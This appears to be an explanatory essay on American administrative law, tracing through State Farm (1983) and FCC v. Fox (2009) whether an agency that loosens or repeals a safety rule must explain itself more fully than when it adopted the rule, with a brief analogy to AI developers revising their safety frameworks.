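# Whether loosening a safety rule should face stricter scrutiny than adopting it

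## Background: how courts review the repeal of a safety rule

American judges have disagreed since the early 1980s about whether an agency that weakens or repeals a safety rule must justify its decision more fully than it did when it made the rule. In the leading case, the government had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts in every new car, and expected the order to save thousands of lives a year. It withdrew the order within a year of a change of president, and in 1983 the Supreme Court had to decide how good the government's reasons needed to be.

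An agency rule is a binding regulation that a government body issues under powers a legislature has given it. Congress passes a statute with a general purpose, such as reducing road deaths, and leaves the agency to work out the details. The agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. Much American law is made this way. Wiseman and Wright (2020), in *Chevron, State Farm, and the Impact of Judicial Doctrine on Bureaucratic Policymaking*, counted an average of 19 final rules for every statute Congress enacted over about four decades. To repeal a rule (called rescission), the agency has to go through the same steps again.

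People harmed by a rule or its repeal can ask a federal court to strike it down. The usual test comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* (2011), requires a court to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance ...". A separate clause lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld.

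Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, judges ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave an explanation that connects the facts to its choice, not whether it chose the best policy. *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (White, 1983), the Supreme Court's opinion in the airbag case, lists the usual ways an agency fails this test. The agency might rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignore an important aspect of the problem, or give an explanation that runs counter to the evidence or is too implausible to be put down to expertise or a difference of view. Courts consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so neither its lawyers nor the judges can supply better ones later. But a court will uphold a decision with an unclear explanation if it can work out the agency's reasoning.

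Scrutiny, meaning how much explanation and evidence a reviewer demands before letting a decision stand, can vary under that same test. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, made this point in the same litigation, in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982). When an agency had declined to make a rule, the court overturned the decision only in "the rarest and most compelling circumstances". In other cases it conducted a "thorough, probing, in-depth review" of the record. A lenient judge can stop once the agency has named a plausible reason, while a strict one reads the studies, checks that each step of the reasoning has support, and asks how the agency dealt with the obvious alternatives. The difference matters most where evidence is thin, because only the strict judge holds the gap against the agency.

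The same question arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence. In a safety framework, an AI developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them, such as tightening security or holding back a release. The developer can later revise the framework. When it drops a precaution it had promised, outsiders, much like a court reviewing a repeal, must decide whether the weaker commitment calls for a better explanation than the original did. The case law can inform their reasoning, but it is not binding here because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to private companies.

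People who argue about this subject tend to treat three different comparisons as one. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, the regulation in the airbag case, provides an example of each.

- Change against first adoption: in 1967 the Department of Transportation issued the original standard, which required seatbelts in all cars. In 1970 it revised the standard to require protection that works without any action by the occupant. Did the 1970 decision need a fuller explanation than the 1967 one merely because it altered an existing rule?
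- Repeal against never acting: in 1981 the department withdrew the requirement for automatic protection. Had it never issued one, and simply turned down a petition asking for it, carmakers would have been equally free to leave the equipment out. Should a court treat the withdrawal as it would treat the refusal?
- Loosening against tightening: in 1977 a new Secretary of Transportation imposed the requirement months after his predecessor had shelved it, and in 1981 another new Secretary reversed him. Both decisions were changes of policy. The 1977 change increased the protection the rule gave and the 1981 change reduced it. Should that affect how much each Secretary had to explain?

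A person can consistently hold that every change of policy needs a special explanation and that loosening a rule needs no more explanation than tightening it.

### The passive-restraint rule and its repeal

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the Secretary of Transportation the job of issuing safety standards for cars, and the Secretary delegated it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The department first required seatbelts, but too few people wore them, so it turned to passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. The two candidates were the airbag and an automatic seatbelt that stays fastened to the door and closes around the passenger.

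About sixty rulemaking notices followed. A 1972 version of the standard required passive protection for everyone in the front seats of cars built after August 1975. In the meantime, manufacturers could fit ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Most chose the interlock. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned it and gave itself the power to veto future standards of this kind.

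In 1976 William Coleman, President Ford's Transportation Secretary, suspended the passive-restraint requirement. He found the technology feasible and affordable but expected the public to resist it, so he proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars instead. Brock Adams, his successor under President Carter, thought the trial unnecessary and within months of taking office issued Modified Standard 208. It required passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984, and manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year. In July 1980, with thousands of equipped cars on the road, it still expected them to save 9,000 more lives a year.

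In February 1981, a month after the Reagan administration took office, Secretary of Transportation Andrew Lewis reopened the rulemaking, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. In April NHTSA delayed the standard by a year and proposed to rescind it. The agency rescinded it in October, before the requirement had taken effect.

NHTSA's stated reason for the repeal was doubt that the standard would raise belt use enough, not doubt about the devices themselves. In 1977 it had assumed that manufacturers would put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40 percent. By 1981 manufacturers planned automatic belts for about 99 percent, nearly all with a buckle that owners could undo once and leave undone. An automatic belt left undone works like a manual belt, and NHTSA estimated that only 11 percent of motorists wore those. The standard would cost around $1 billion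 a year. NHTSA calculated that belt use had to rise by 13 percentage points to justify the expense, but it could not reliably predict a rise of even five. It also feared that people who had paid for a belt they never used would turn against safety regulation generally.

The insurer State Farm and a trade association of insurers went to court. Even on NHTSA's own 1981 figures, the standard's benefits depended heavily on the forecast of belt use. If use rose to 60 percent, the standard would prevent 8,750 deaths a year and eventually save $4.3 billion a year in insurance premiums.

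### Three standards of review

The manufacturers' trade association asked for the most lenient standard, the one courts apply when an agency refuses to issue a rule, since repealing a rule has the same result. The D.C. Circuit had conceded that a rescission at first looks more like a refusal to act than a decision to act. Courts review refusals leniently because the agency may want to spend scarce resources on more pressing problems, or may think the problem trivial. Neither reason fits the 1981 repeal very well. NHTSA had already spent years on passive restraints, and had published estimates that they would save thousands of lives.

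The Department of Transportation accepted that courts should review a repeal under the same ordinary standard as an adoption, which requires the decision to be rational, take account of the relevant factors and stay within the agency's authority. But it suggested that this standard required no more than the minimal rationality a statute needs to survive a constitutional challenge. Justice White rejected this because an agency carrying out a statute does not enjoy the presumption that courts extend to laws passed by Congress.

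The appeals court had used a heightened standard. Judge Abner Mikva, who wrote its opinion, regarded abrupt reversals as danger signals that an agency may be ignoring the will of Congress. He looked for that will in three episodes. In 1974 Congress banned the interlock but left the department free to pursue passive restraints. In 1977 it did not use its power to veto Adams's standard. In 1980 majorities in both houses supported some form of mandatory passive restraint, although no bill became law. Mikva took these episodes as a congressional commitment to automatic protection, and concluded that an agency "must have increasingly clear and convincing reasons the more it departs" from the path Congress has marked.

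This heightened standard of review rested on how Congress had reacted to one particular regulation, so it would not have covered every repeal. It did not single out loosening either. Mikva wrote that the court's review should be as searching as its 1979 review of Adams's safety standard in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, where, as Wright put it, the petitioners attacked the rule from opposite sides. The court upheld that safety standard only after requiring the department to show that it was changing policy deliberately, because Adams had just reversed Coleman. So the D.C. Circuit had already asked for an explanation of change when the change tightened a rule.

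The heightened review affected how the appeals court handled uncertainty. NHTSA had rescinded the standard because it could not tell whether belt use would rise enough. But Mikva reasoned that because the agency had once found that the rule would save lives efficiently, it now needed some evidence that belt use would fail to rise, and he found "not one iota". Without such evidence, he wrote, the repeal could stand only if the agency had a good justification for refusing to look for more.

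### What the Supreme Court held

The Supreme Court also found the repeal arbitrary and capricious, but it rejected both the lenient standard and the heightened one. All nine justices joined the part of the opinion that decided which standard applies.

White answered the manufacturers first with the text of the 1966 Act, which provides for judicial review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a safety standard and does not distinguish among them. Treating a revocation as a refusal to act would make the provision for reviewing revocations pointless. He also argued that an agency that revokes a rule reverses its own former view of the proper course. A settled policy reflects the agency's informed judgment about how to carry out what Congress wanted. White therefore wrote, borrowing from a 1973 railway case, that there is at least a presumption that keeping to the policy will serve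 those aims best. An agency that rescinds a rule must therefore explain the change more fully than the law may require "when an agency does not act in the first instance".

The manufacturers had argued as if the law presumed against regulation. White answered that if Congress had established any presumption, it was "against changes in current policy that are not justified by the rulemaking record", not against safety regulation. This protects an existing rule less than it may seem to, because a change that the record does not justify would fail ordinary review anyway. It does settle that when the agency's explanation is inadequate, the existing rule remains and the agency has to try again. White also allowed that a repeal may be easier to justify than a new rule, because it may spare people the costs of compliance, but he held that the same standard of review applies whether an agency loosens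 a rule or tightens it.

The Court rejected the heightened standard as well as the lenient one. It had never allowed later events in Congress to raise or lower the standard of review, and State Farm itself had conceded the point. White also doubted the appeals court's reading of the congressional history. In 1979, for instance, the House had voted overwhelmingly to deny funds for any restraint standard that did not let buyers choose manual belts.

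The repeal still failed, most clearly on the question of airbags. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious remedy was to stop accepting them and require airbags. NHTSA still considered airbags effective, but its statement of reasons did not mention an airbags-only rule. In court, the manufacturers raised several objections to such a rule, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the agency had not given those reasons itself. White acknowledged that an agency need not consider every conceivable alternative, but airbags were already one of the two ways to comply with the standard being repealed.

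The Court split five to four on the detachable belts. White accepted much of NHTSA's position, including its doubts about the available surveys. Drivers of Volkswagen Rabbits wore automatic belts 84 percent of the time and manual belts 34 percent, but those automatic belts came with an interlock, and NHTSA thought their buyers were unrepresentative. White left that judgment to the agency. He also retreated significantly from the appeals court's position by rejecting the idea that a repeal needs direct evidence. An agency may revoke a standard because of serious uncertainty if the record supports the doubt and the agency explains it. It may not simply cite "substantial uncertainty", and it should generally explain why it is repealing the rule without first looking for more evidence.

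NHTSA had overlooked the effect of inertia. Someone who has detached an automatic belt needs to reconnect it only once for it to work by itself again, whereas a manual belt requires a new decision on every trip. Since between 20 and 50 percent of motorists wore belts some of the time, there was reason to expect that automatic belts would turn occasional users into regular ones. NHTSA might have had an answer to this, but it had not given one. It had also dismissed belts that do not detach by grouping them with the unpopular interlock, although in 1978 it had approved a design with an emergency release and found that it would not seriously hinder escape.

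The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA for further consideration rather than ordering it to keep the standard. It noted that the agency had good enough grounds to suspend the requirement in the meantime, but not to rescind it. According to a later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, the Department of Transportation eventually required passive restraints again, phasing them in over four years from September 1986.

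### The partial dissent

Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Burger and Justices Powell and O'Connor, agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it was giving up airbags and non-detachable belts. He disagreed with the majority about detachable belts, because he thought the agency's explanation was "by no means a model" but adequate. NHTSA had acknowledged that belt use might rise a little and had judged the gain not worth the cost. Rehnquist thought this showed a rational connection between the facts and the agency's choice, which was all the law required.

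He also wrote that the agency's new view seemed to be related to the election of a president from a different party, which the majority had not discussed. He saw nothing wrong with such a connection, since one administration may give more weight than another to public resistance or to uncertainty about benefits. He called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reassess the costs and benefits of its programmes. But he added that the agency must stay within the bounds Congress has set, and that a new administration may not refuse to enforce laws it dislikes.

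Wiseman and Wright read the decision as a bar on rescinding rules simply because new administrators dislike them, which fairly describes its effect. But White did not answer Rehnquist on elections, and he accepted in his closing passage that an agency's view of the public interest may change even when circumstances do not, provided the agency gives a reasoned analysis. The two positions are closer than they first appear, but they differ when the only change is how officials weigh the same evidence. *Agency U-Turns*, a post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, argues that courts should not accept a change of administration as a justification in itself, because with two polarised parties policy would swing back and forth. Rehnquist's argument still has force, since voters who elect a president on a promise to regulate less have some claim to see it carried out.

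### What the case left open

White held that an agency must explain a repeal more fully than a decision never to act. He did not explicitly say whether a repeal also needs more explanation than adopting a rule. The holding that one test covers both does not settle this, because the same test can require a longer explanation when there is more to explain. The agency that repealed the airbag requirement in 1981 had to address its own 1977 findings, while the officials who wrote the first seatbelt standard in 1967 had no earlier standard to account for.

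White's wording favours the narrow reading. He referred to an agency that "does not act", and he was answering manufacturers who wanted the standard for inaction. His reasoning, however, applies more broadly. He gave the reversal of the agency's former views as a reason for asking more of a repeal, and an agency making its first rule on a subject has no former views to reverse. If reversal calls for the extra explanation, then a repeal should need more explanation than a first adoption, and so should a tightening that overturns an earlier decision.

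In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.*, Scalia (2009), writing for a majority of five, read the phrase from State Farm as a comparison only with inaction. The four dissenters read State Farm as requiring an agency to explain the change whenever it reverses its policy.

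## What the majority and the dissent required in FCC v. Fox

In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, announced that a broadcaster could break the law by airing a single swear word. For about 25 years it had normally let "fleeting" expletives pass. In *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc., et al* (2009), five U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the change, and four would have sent it back to the agency for a better explanation.

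The FCC had tightened its policy, restricting broadcasters more to protect children in the audience. The case decided how courts review a change of policy. It did not address loosening specifically, and no justice proposed a different test for changes that reduce protection. The decision bears most directly on whether changing a policy should face stricter review than adopting one for the first time.

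### How the FCC changed its policy

Federal law bans indecent language from the airwaves, and Congress has instructed the FCC to enforce the ban between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The FCC first enforced it in 1975, over a daytime radio broadcast of a twelve-minute monologue in which the comedian George Carlin kept repeating a handful of swear words. The Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to four in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). But two justices in the majority, Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, noted that the Court was not ruling on the isolated use of an offensive word. The FCC would have lost without their votes, and it promised to keep strictly within the ruling. In 1987 it widened its definition of indecency, but when someone used a swear word for emphasis rather than to describe sex or excretion, it still looked for deliberate and repeated use before calling the language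 indecent.

During NBC's broadcast of the Golden Globe Awards, the singer Bono used the F-word to emphasise his delight. The FCC's enforcement staff saw no violation, but the commissioners overruled them in March 2004 and said that earlier rulings to the contrary were "no longer good law". In 2006 they applied the new policy to Fox's live broadcasts of the Billboard Music Awards in 2002 and 2003, in which Cher and Nicole Richie had sworn. They imposed no fines in any of these cases.

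The FCC gave several reasons for the change. A swear word offends because of its sexual or excretory meaning, so it made little sense to treat emphatic and literal uses differently. An automatic exemption forced viewers, including children, to take "the first blow", and in principle it would let stations air expletives all day if they aired them one at a time. Better technology had also made it easier to bleep out a single word.

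Fox and the other networks challenged the policy and won in the Second Circuit's *Fox Television Stations, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007). Under that court's precedents, an agency changing its policy had to explain why its original reasons no longer settled the matter and why the new policy carried out the statute "as well as or better than" the old one. An agency could meet the first requirement by discussing its own past thinking, but the second required it to compare the two policies and persuade the judges that the new one was at least as good. In a 1982 case, the D.C. Circuit had similarly described its review as "heightened somewhat" when an agency reverses course.

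### What the majority required

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that every policy change requires more searching review. He accepted State Farm's distinction between repealing a rule and never making one, because the Administrative Procedure Act deals with failures to act in a separate clause. But he found nothing in the Act that separates an agency's first action on a subject from later action that undoes or revises it.

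Scalia then wrote that an agency changing its policy must ordinarily show that it knows it is doing so, which means it may not depart from a policy silently or disregard a rule that is still on the books. The statute must permit the new policy, and the agency must have good reasons for it. The agency must also believe the new policy is better, but Scalia thought a deliberate change was enough to show that belief. The agency does not have to convince a court that its new reasons are stronger than its old ones.

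Under Scalia's majority opinion, an agency "need not always" justify a changed policy in more detail than it would if it had no earlier policy. It must do so when the new policy rests on facts that contradict those behind the old one (the earlier-findings exception), or when people have serious reliance interests, meaning that they arranged their affairs expecting the old policy to continue. Scalia introduced both situations with the words "for example", so there may be others. In such cases, he wrote, the agency must give a further explanation because it is disregarding "facts and circumstances that underlay or were engendered by the prior policy". The change in policy alone does not require one.

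Scalia upheld the new policy because the FCC had openly disavowed its earlier rulings and its reasons were rational. The FCC had been lenient for decades because it thought the Constitution might require leniency. One could call that belief a circumstance that underlay the old policy, but Scalia did not apply the phrase that broadly.

The Second Circuit had also faulted the FCC for offering no evidence that a fleeting expletive harms anyone. Scalia replied that nobody could run the necessary experiment, which would mean deliberately exposing some children to indecent broadcasts for years while shielding others. In State Farm, by contrast, the agency could readily have obtained data on the costs and benefits of airbags and automatic seatbelts. Scalia thought it was enough in Fox to know that children copy what they see, and Congress had already decided that indecent material was harmful. His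 distinction helps any agency that has to act on scarce evidence, whether it is tightening a rule or loosening one, but not an agency that could have obtained the evidence and did not try.

### The dispute over State Farm

Both sides cited State Farm in support. Scalia read the case as comparing a repeal only with inaction, and concluded that it required nothing extra of an agency just because it was changing its policy. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the main dissent, pointed to White's remark that revoking a rule reverses the agency's former views. An agency can reverse its views without repealing a rule, as the FCC had done, so Breyer read the case as covering policy changes generally.

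Scalia and Breyer also disagreed about the presumption in favour of settled policy that White had borrowed from a 1973 railway case. According to Scalia, the four justices who relied on it in that case had used it only to require some explanation, so that a court could understand the agency's decision, and had not claimed any power to weigh the merits of the change. Breyer did not claim that power either. He wanted the agency to say why it now rejected its earlier judgment, and a court can require this without deciding which judgment is wiser.

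Breyer could also cite *Verizon Communications v. FCC* (2002) against Scalia. In that case, Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas joined a passage saying that *State Farm* "may be read as prescribing more searching judicial review" when an agency changes its interpretation of a statute. The passage was not a holding, but it shows that three members of the *Fox* majority had considered the broader reading possible. Scalia accurately describes what *State Farm* literally compared, but he leaves Breyer's point about the reasoning in that case largely unanswered.

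### The dissent's question: "Why did you change?"

Breyer, joined by Justices Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg, argued that an agency changing its policy must explain why the new policy is a good one and also answer the question, "Why did you change?" He thought a rational answer typically requires a more complete explanation than the agency would need if it had no earlier policy.

Breyer illustrated this with an imaginary official who has to decide which side of the road people should drive on. The official thinks both sides are equally good, so he flips a coin. Breyer was willing to assume that this is a rational explanation for the first choice. But he said it would not be rational at all as an explanation for moving everyone from the right to the left 25 years later.

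The example shows that a reason can be good enough for a first choice but not for a change. It does less to distinguish Breyer's position from Scalia's, because drivers, carmakers and road builders would have spent 25 years adapting to the old rule, and the majority's own exception would require the official to address their reliance interests. The example is much weaker without those interests. If an office flipped a coin to change the colour of a form, few people would think the office owed them a fuller explanation than it gave for the original colour.

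Breyer broke his question into three parts: why the agency now rejects the considerations that led it to the old policy, what has changed in the world, and what other good reasons there are for departing from that policy. He said expressly that an agency can meet this why-change duty without proving that its new policy is better, and he denied that he was asking for a "heightened standard" of review. Courts would apply the ordinary standard, treating the agency's earlier view as one of the relevant facts.

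Breyer conceded that an agency can sometimes say only that it now weighs the relevant considerations differently. He expected more when the old policy rested on particular findings of fact, a view of the law, or a special need such as coordinating with another agency. The agency should then explain why those earlier views no longer control its decision. Breyer repeatedly qualified this duty with the words "sometimes (not always)".

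*Administrative Change* (Kozel and Pojanowski 2011) describes the dissenters as generally requiring an agency to explain why its new policy is superior to the old one. That overstates the dissent, because an agency can explain why it changed a policy without ranking the two. The paper is more accurate in its broader observation that the majority presumed a change needs no special explanation, the dissenters presumed it does, and each side allowed exceptions to its presumption.

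### What the dissent thought the FCC had left out

Breyer's main complaint was that the FCC had not dealt with the First Amendment. In 1978, 1983 and 1987, the agency had said it tolerated fleeting expletives because of the limits it saw in *Pacifica*. In 2001 it had said that it must choose the least restrictive means of regulating indecent speech. When it dropped the policy, it said only that *Pacifica* had left open the question of an occasional expletive. Breyer counted 28 words on the point, which the agency had used in two separate orders.

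Scalia replied that the 2006 order devoted more than 1,300 words to the First Amendment. Breyer answered that those words addressed a different objection, that changes in the broadcasting industry had made all regulation of indecency unconstitutional. Breyer's argument seems stronger. *Pacifica* left the question open, and that helps show that the new policy might be lawful, but it does not explain why an agency that had stayed well clear of a constitutional problem for 25 years no longer wanted to.

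Breyer's other complaint concerned small local stations. The FCC had relied on improvements in bleeping technology, but broadcasters had told the agency that the equipment could cost up to $100,000 to install and run for a year. A station that could not afford this might stop covering council meetings, school sports and parades rather than risk a fine of up to $325,000. One station manager had already ordered his news staff to stop most live coverage of events with crowds. According to Breyer, the FCC "said nothing at all" in response.

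Scalia doubted that small-town broadcasters faced much risk, and noted that the FCC had promised to consider the circumstances of each case. But the order did not discuss stations that could not afford the equipment. Breyer's objection to this omission applied State Farm's ordinary requirement that an agency consider important aspects of the problem. It has little to do with the change in policy, since an agency adopting its first indecency policy would also have to consider the effect on local stations.

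Breyer then turned to the reasons that the FCC did give. The agency had always known that the words were coarse, and it had used the "first blow" theory for years while tolerating fleeting expletives. It raised the possibility that stations would air expletives one at a time, but did not claim that any had done so in the 25 years of the old policy. Only the bleeping technology was new. Breyer concluded that the FCC's answer amounted to "We like the new policy better", which might be enough for an elected official but not for an agency making a major change.

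The FCC announced its new policy while ruling on complaints, without the public comment period that normally precedes a rule. Breyer argued that if the agency had used notice and comment, courts would clearly have set the policy aside for ignoring these two issues, because an agency must respond to significant comments. If he was right, the dispute matters less when an agency repeals an ordinary regulation, because opponents can submit the old rule's reasons as comments, and the agency must answer them whether or not it owes a separate explanation for the change.

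The majority left the constitutional question for later proceedings. SCOTUSblog's case page for *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* lists a July 2010 headline announcing that the fleeting-expletive ban was lifted.

### Distance from the voters

Breyer also thought it was especially important for courts to check that the FCC had real reasons for its decisions, because voters could not readily punish its commissioners for bad ones. As he described the law in 2009, the commissioners served fixed terms and did not answer directly to voters. Congress had insulated them deliberately so that politics would not sway broadcasting policy too easily.

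In a part of his opinion that only four justices supported, Scalia answered that independent agencies are sheltered from the president but not from politics, because Congress pressures them instead. At two hearings in early 2004, members of a House subcommittee criticised the FCC for weak enforcement, and the FCC changed its policy about three weeks after the second. Scalia also pointed out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not distinguish between independent agencies and others, and that the Court had reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency, which is not independent, as closely as any other agency.

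Scalia's textual objection is strong against reviewing independent agencies by a stricter standard, but it does not defeat an agency's duty to explain why it changed its policy. Breyer took that duty mainly from State Farm, a case about a department under the president's control. The hearings suggest that elected politicians wanted the change, but nothing in the opinions indicates that the FCC had offered this as its reason.

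Justice John Paul Stevens joined Breyer's dissent and also wrote his own, which proposed "a strong presumption" that the FCC's first policy matches what Congress wanted when it gave the agency its powers. He would therefore have required the agency to show why its prior policy "is no longer sound" before changing it, particularly when the policy had worked for decades and broadcasters had an interest in stability. Stevens went further than Breyer, who asked the agency to discuss its old reasons but did not presume that they were right. No other justice joined Stevens's opinion.

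Stevens's presumption favors whichever policy came first. In Fox, that was the more permissive policy, so the presumption would have made it harder to increase protection for children. Scalia objected that the "dead hand" of a former congressional committee should not limit the discretion a statute gives an agency. The FCC had already changed its approach in 1987, and Stevens did not explain why its views from 1978 should be better evidence of what Congress wanted in the statute than its views from 1987 or 2004.

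### Kennedy's fifth vote

Justice Anthony Kennedy joined all of Scalia's opinion except the reply to the dissents, giving the majority's test its fifth vote. But he wrote separately that a change of course may be arbitrary if the agency reverses an earlier determination without a reasoned explanation. He agreed with Breyer that in those circumstances the agency must explain why it now rejects the considerations behind its initial policy.

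Kennedy thought the answer depended on the case. An agency may change its policy because of scientific discoveries or new technology, and it may have plenty of data from years of experience to support the new rule. At other times the circumstances are so new that the agency has to make predictions as difficult as the ones it made originally. He was most concerned about agencies that ignore their own findings. As he read State Farm, the repeal failed because the agency had not addressed its earlier finding that airbags save lives.

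Kennedy agreed with part of Breyer's reasoning but voted the other way because the FCC had based its old policy on its reading of *Pacifica*, not on findings about broadcasting or its audience. The FCC had now changed that reading and said so. Kennedy admitted that its explanation was not a model for agencies to follow, but he thought it was sufficient. Breyer expected an agency to account for an earlier view of the law much as it would for an earlier finding of fact.

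Kozel and Pojanowski would go further than Breyer on this point. They distinguish between an agency changing its policy judgment and an agency announcing that an unchanged legal text now means something different. They would have courts defer substantially to the policy judgment but give no deference to the new reading, because people need to know what the law is. The FCC's revised view of *Pacifica* looks at least partly like such a reading. On their theory, the legal basis of the old policy would therefore be a reason to require more of the agency, not less, as Kennedy thought.

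Because of Kennedy's separate opinion, scholars have found two overlapping majorities in the case. Murphy (2010), in *Politics and Policy Change in American Administrative Law*, counts five justices behind Scalia and five behind Breyer, with Kennedy in both groups. Kozel and Pojanowski similarly find one coalition of five against applying heightened scrutiny to every change, and another in favour of more rigorous review for some changes. These positions are compatible because a court can refuse to apply a stricter standard to every change and still require an agency to account for the earlier findings it abandons.

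Keller (2009), in *Depoliticizing Judicial Review of Agency Rulemaking*, goes much further, arguing that Fox implicitly discarded State Farm's list of the ways an agency can fail review. Keller was Kennedy's law clerk at the time but was writing for himself. Breyer relied on the list, while Scalia and Kennedy never mentioned it and asked only whether the FCC's reasons were rational. Their silence is weak support for Keller's conclusion, especially as Scalia cited State Farm for the duty to examine relevant data and treated the case as a sound example of a court demanding evidence. Later decisions also count against the idea that Fox made review ineffective. Sturges (2020), in *No Road to Change*, describes a "remarkable string" of decisions faulting the Trump administration for failing to meet the Fox standard when it rolled back environmental rules.

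### Four explanations under three tests

Suppose a road-safety agency limited heavy trucks to 60 miles an hour. It estimated that this would save 100 lives a year compared with a limit of 65, and judged the gain worth the slower deliveries. It now raises the limit to 65. The table shows how four possible explanations for the change would probably fare under each test. Heightened scrutiny here means that the agency must show that the new limit serves the statute at least as well as the old one.

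| The agency's explanation | The Fox majority | The why-change duty | Heightened scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We prefer the higher limit." | Fails: no reason for the new limit | Fails: no answer about the old reasons | Fails |
| "We still expect 100 more deaths, but we now give more weight to slow deliveries." | Passes, if the statute allows that weighting | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| "A new study puts the figure at 10 deaths, and here is why we trust it." | Passes | Passes | Passes only if the study is strong enough to show that 65 is at least as good |
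| Silence about the old limit | Fails: no awareness of change | Fails | Fails |

Breyer feared that the majority would let an agency explain a change by saying only "we prefer the new policy". That answer alone should fail Scalia's test, because he required good reasons for the new policy as well as a belief that it is better. Breyer's fear is more realistic if the agency adds some ordinary advantages of the higher limit, such as faster deliveries, which it knew about when it chose 60. The agency would then meet Scalia's requirement of good reasons without explaining why those advantages outweigh its original reasons now when they did not before.

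Even this explanation should fail under both opinions in the truck example, because the agency would be ignoring its own estimate of 100 lives. Scalia wrote that disregarding the facts behind an earlier policy requires a reasoned explanation. The two opinions would lead to different results only if the old limit rested on something other than a factual finding. Suppose the agency had chosen 60 because it read the statute as requiring it to favour safety in cases of doubt, and it now adopts 65 to speed up deliveries without explaining why it no longer follows that reading. Scalia would probably uphold the new limit if the statute permits it, while Breyer would send it back to the agency. The FCC did something close to this, which is why the case divided the Court.

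The difference between the why-change duty and heightened scrutiny is larger, and it appears when an agency changes its priorities or faces real uncertainty. If the new study showed only that the old estimate was unreliable, the agency might satisfy both Scalia and Breyer by explaining why the doubt was serious and why it was not waiting for better evidence. But it could hardly show that 65 was at least as good, so heightened scrutiny would block a change that the why-change duty would allow, at least until someone resolved the uncertainty.

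None of the three tests depends on whether the agency is loosening or tightening a rule. An agency that lowered the limit from 65 to 60 would face the same questions, and under heightened scrutiny it too might lose for lack of proof. For a safety rule that rests on estimates of deaths and injuries, the choice between Scalia's test and Breyer's will often matter less than how thoroughly a court makes the agency address those estimates.

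## When an agency must still answer its earlier findings

When an agency adopts a safety rule, it usually publishes estimates of how many people the hazard kills or injures and how much of that harm the rule would prevent. If it later repeals the rule based on facts that contradict those estimates, even the Fox majority would require a fuller explanation. So repealing a safety rule might be harder in practice than adopting one, although the formal standard of review is the same.

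In *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, Shapiro (2019) describes judges as sceptical of repeals because the agency has to overcome the record it compiled when it made the rule. Unless the agency was originally mistaken or circumstances have changed, it will struggle to persuade a court that the problem needs no rule. Weakening a rule is easier to defend, since judges accept that an agency usually has more than one reasonable option. Never making a rule is the easiest to defend, partly because challengers have no record to use against the agency.

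This ranking shows that repeal is harder than modification or inaction, but not that it is harder than adoption. An agency adopting a major rule has to compile the whole record itself, which Shapiro says takes four to eight years or more. An agency repealing the rule inherits that record and can search it for weaknesses. Unlike the adopting agency, however, it faces an official finding against its position.

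The claim also depends on the assumption that loosening contradicts earlier findings more often than tightening does. The exception applies in both directions, but nearly every safety rule comes with a finding of danger, while agencies seldom publish findings that a hazard they have never regulated is harmless. The assumption is plausible for an agency's first rule on a hazard. It is weaker where the agency has revised a limit several times and defended each version as adequate.

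### Ways around the findings

An agency can often repeal a rule on grounds that don't contradict its earlier findings, so the premise that a repeal must contradict them is the weakest.

An agency can repeal a rule on the ground that the statute never permitted it, in which case the agency's earlier findings about the danger make no difference. Until 2024, courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, so an agency now has to persuade judges that its reading is the best one. By relying on a legal ground, the agency avoids arguing about facts but gives up most of the deference it would have received on them. Relying on law alone is also risky, because a court that reads the statute differently cannot uphold the repeal for reasons the agency did not give.

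An agency can instead accept that the rule saves lives and argue that it costs too much, but it must still answer its earlier cost estimate. If it first estimated the cost at $1 billion a year and now estimates $3 billion, it has to explain the difference. Experience with the rule may provide a good explanation, but it may also weaken the case for repeal. Shapiro points out that companies already complying with a rule have spent much of the money, so repealing it may save them less than the original estimate suggests.

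The third route is to keep the old figures but weigh them differently, as the road-safety agency did when it still expected 100 more deaths but gave more weight to slow deliveries. Dana and Barsa (2018), in *Judicial Review in an Age of Hyper-Polarization and Alternative Facts*, expect close review of facts to push some agencies this way. These agencies would say that the change does not rest on facts and defend it by their values, and courts would decide whether the statute lets them consider those values. Dana and Barsa see problems with this but prefer it to courts approving decisions that agencies only claim to base on facts. Officials may be reluctant to take this route because they must say publicly that they will accept more deaths. Some statutes also rule it out by requiring the agency to act once it finds a danger.

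Dana and Barsa suggest that drafters of statutes and regulations could narrow these routes in advance by requiring an agency to make specific factual findings before it changes course. Their example is the fuel-economy standards that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted under President Obama in 2012 and reaffirmed in January 2017, days before he left office. The Trump administration then reopened the review. Dana and Barsa thought the review clause in the original regulation gave the administration too much freedom to do so without new findings.

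### Three later Supreme Court cases

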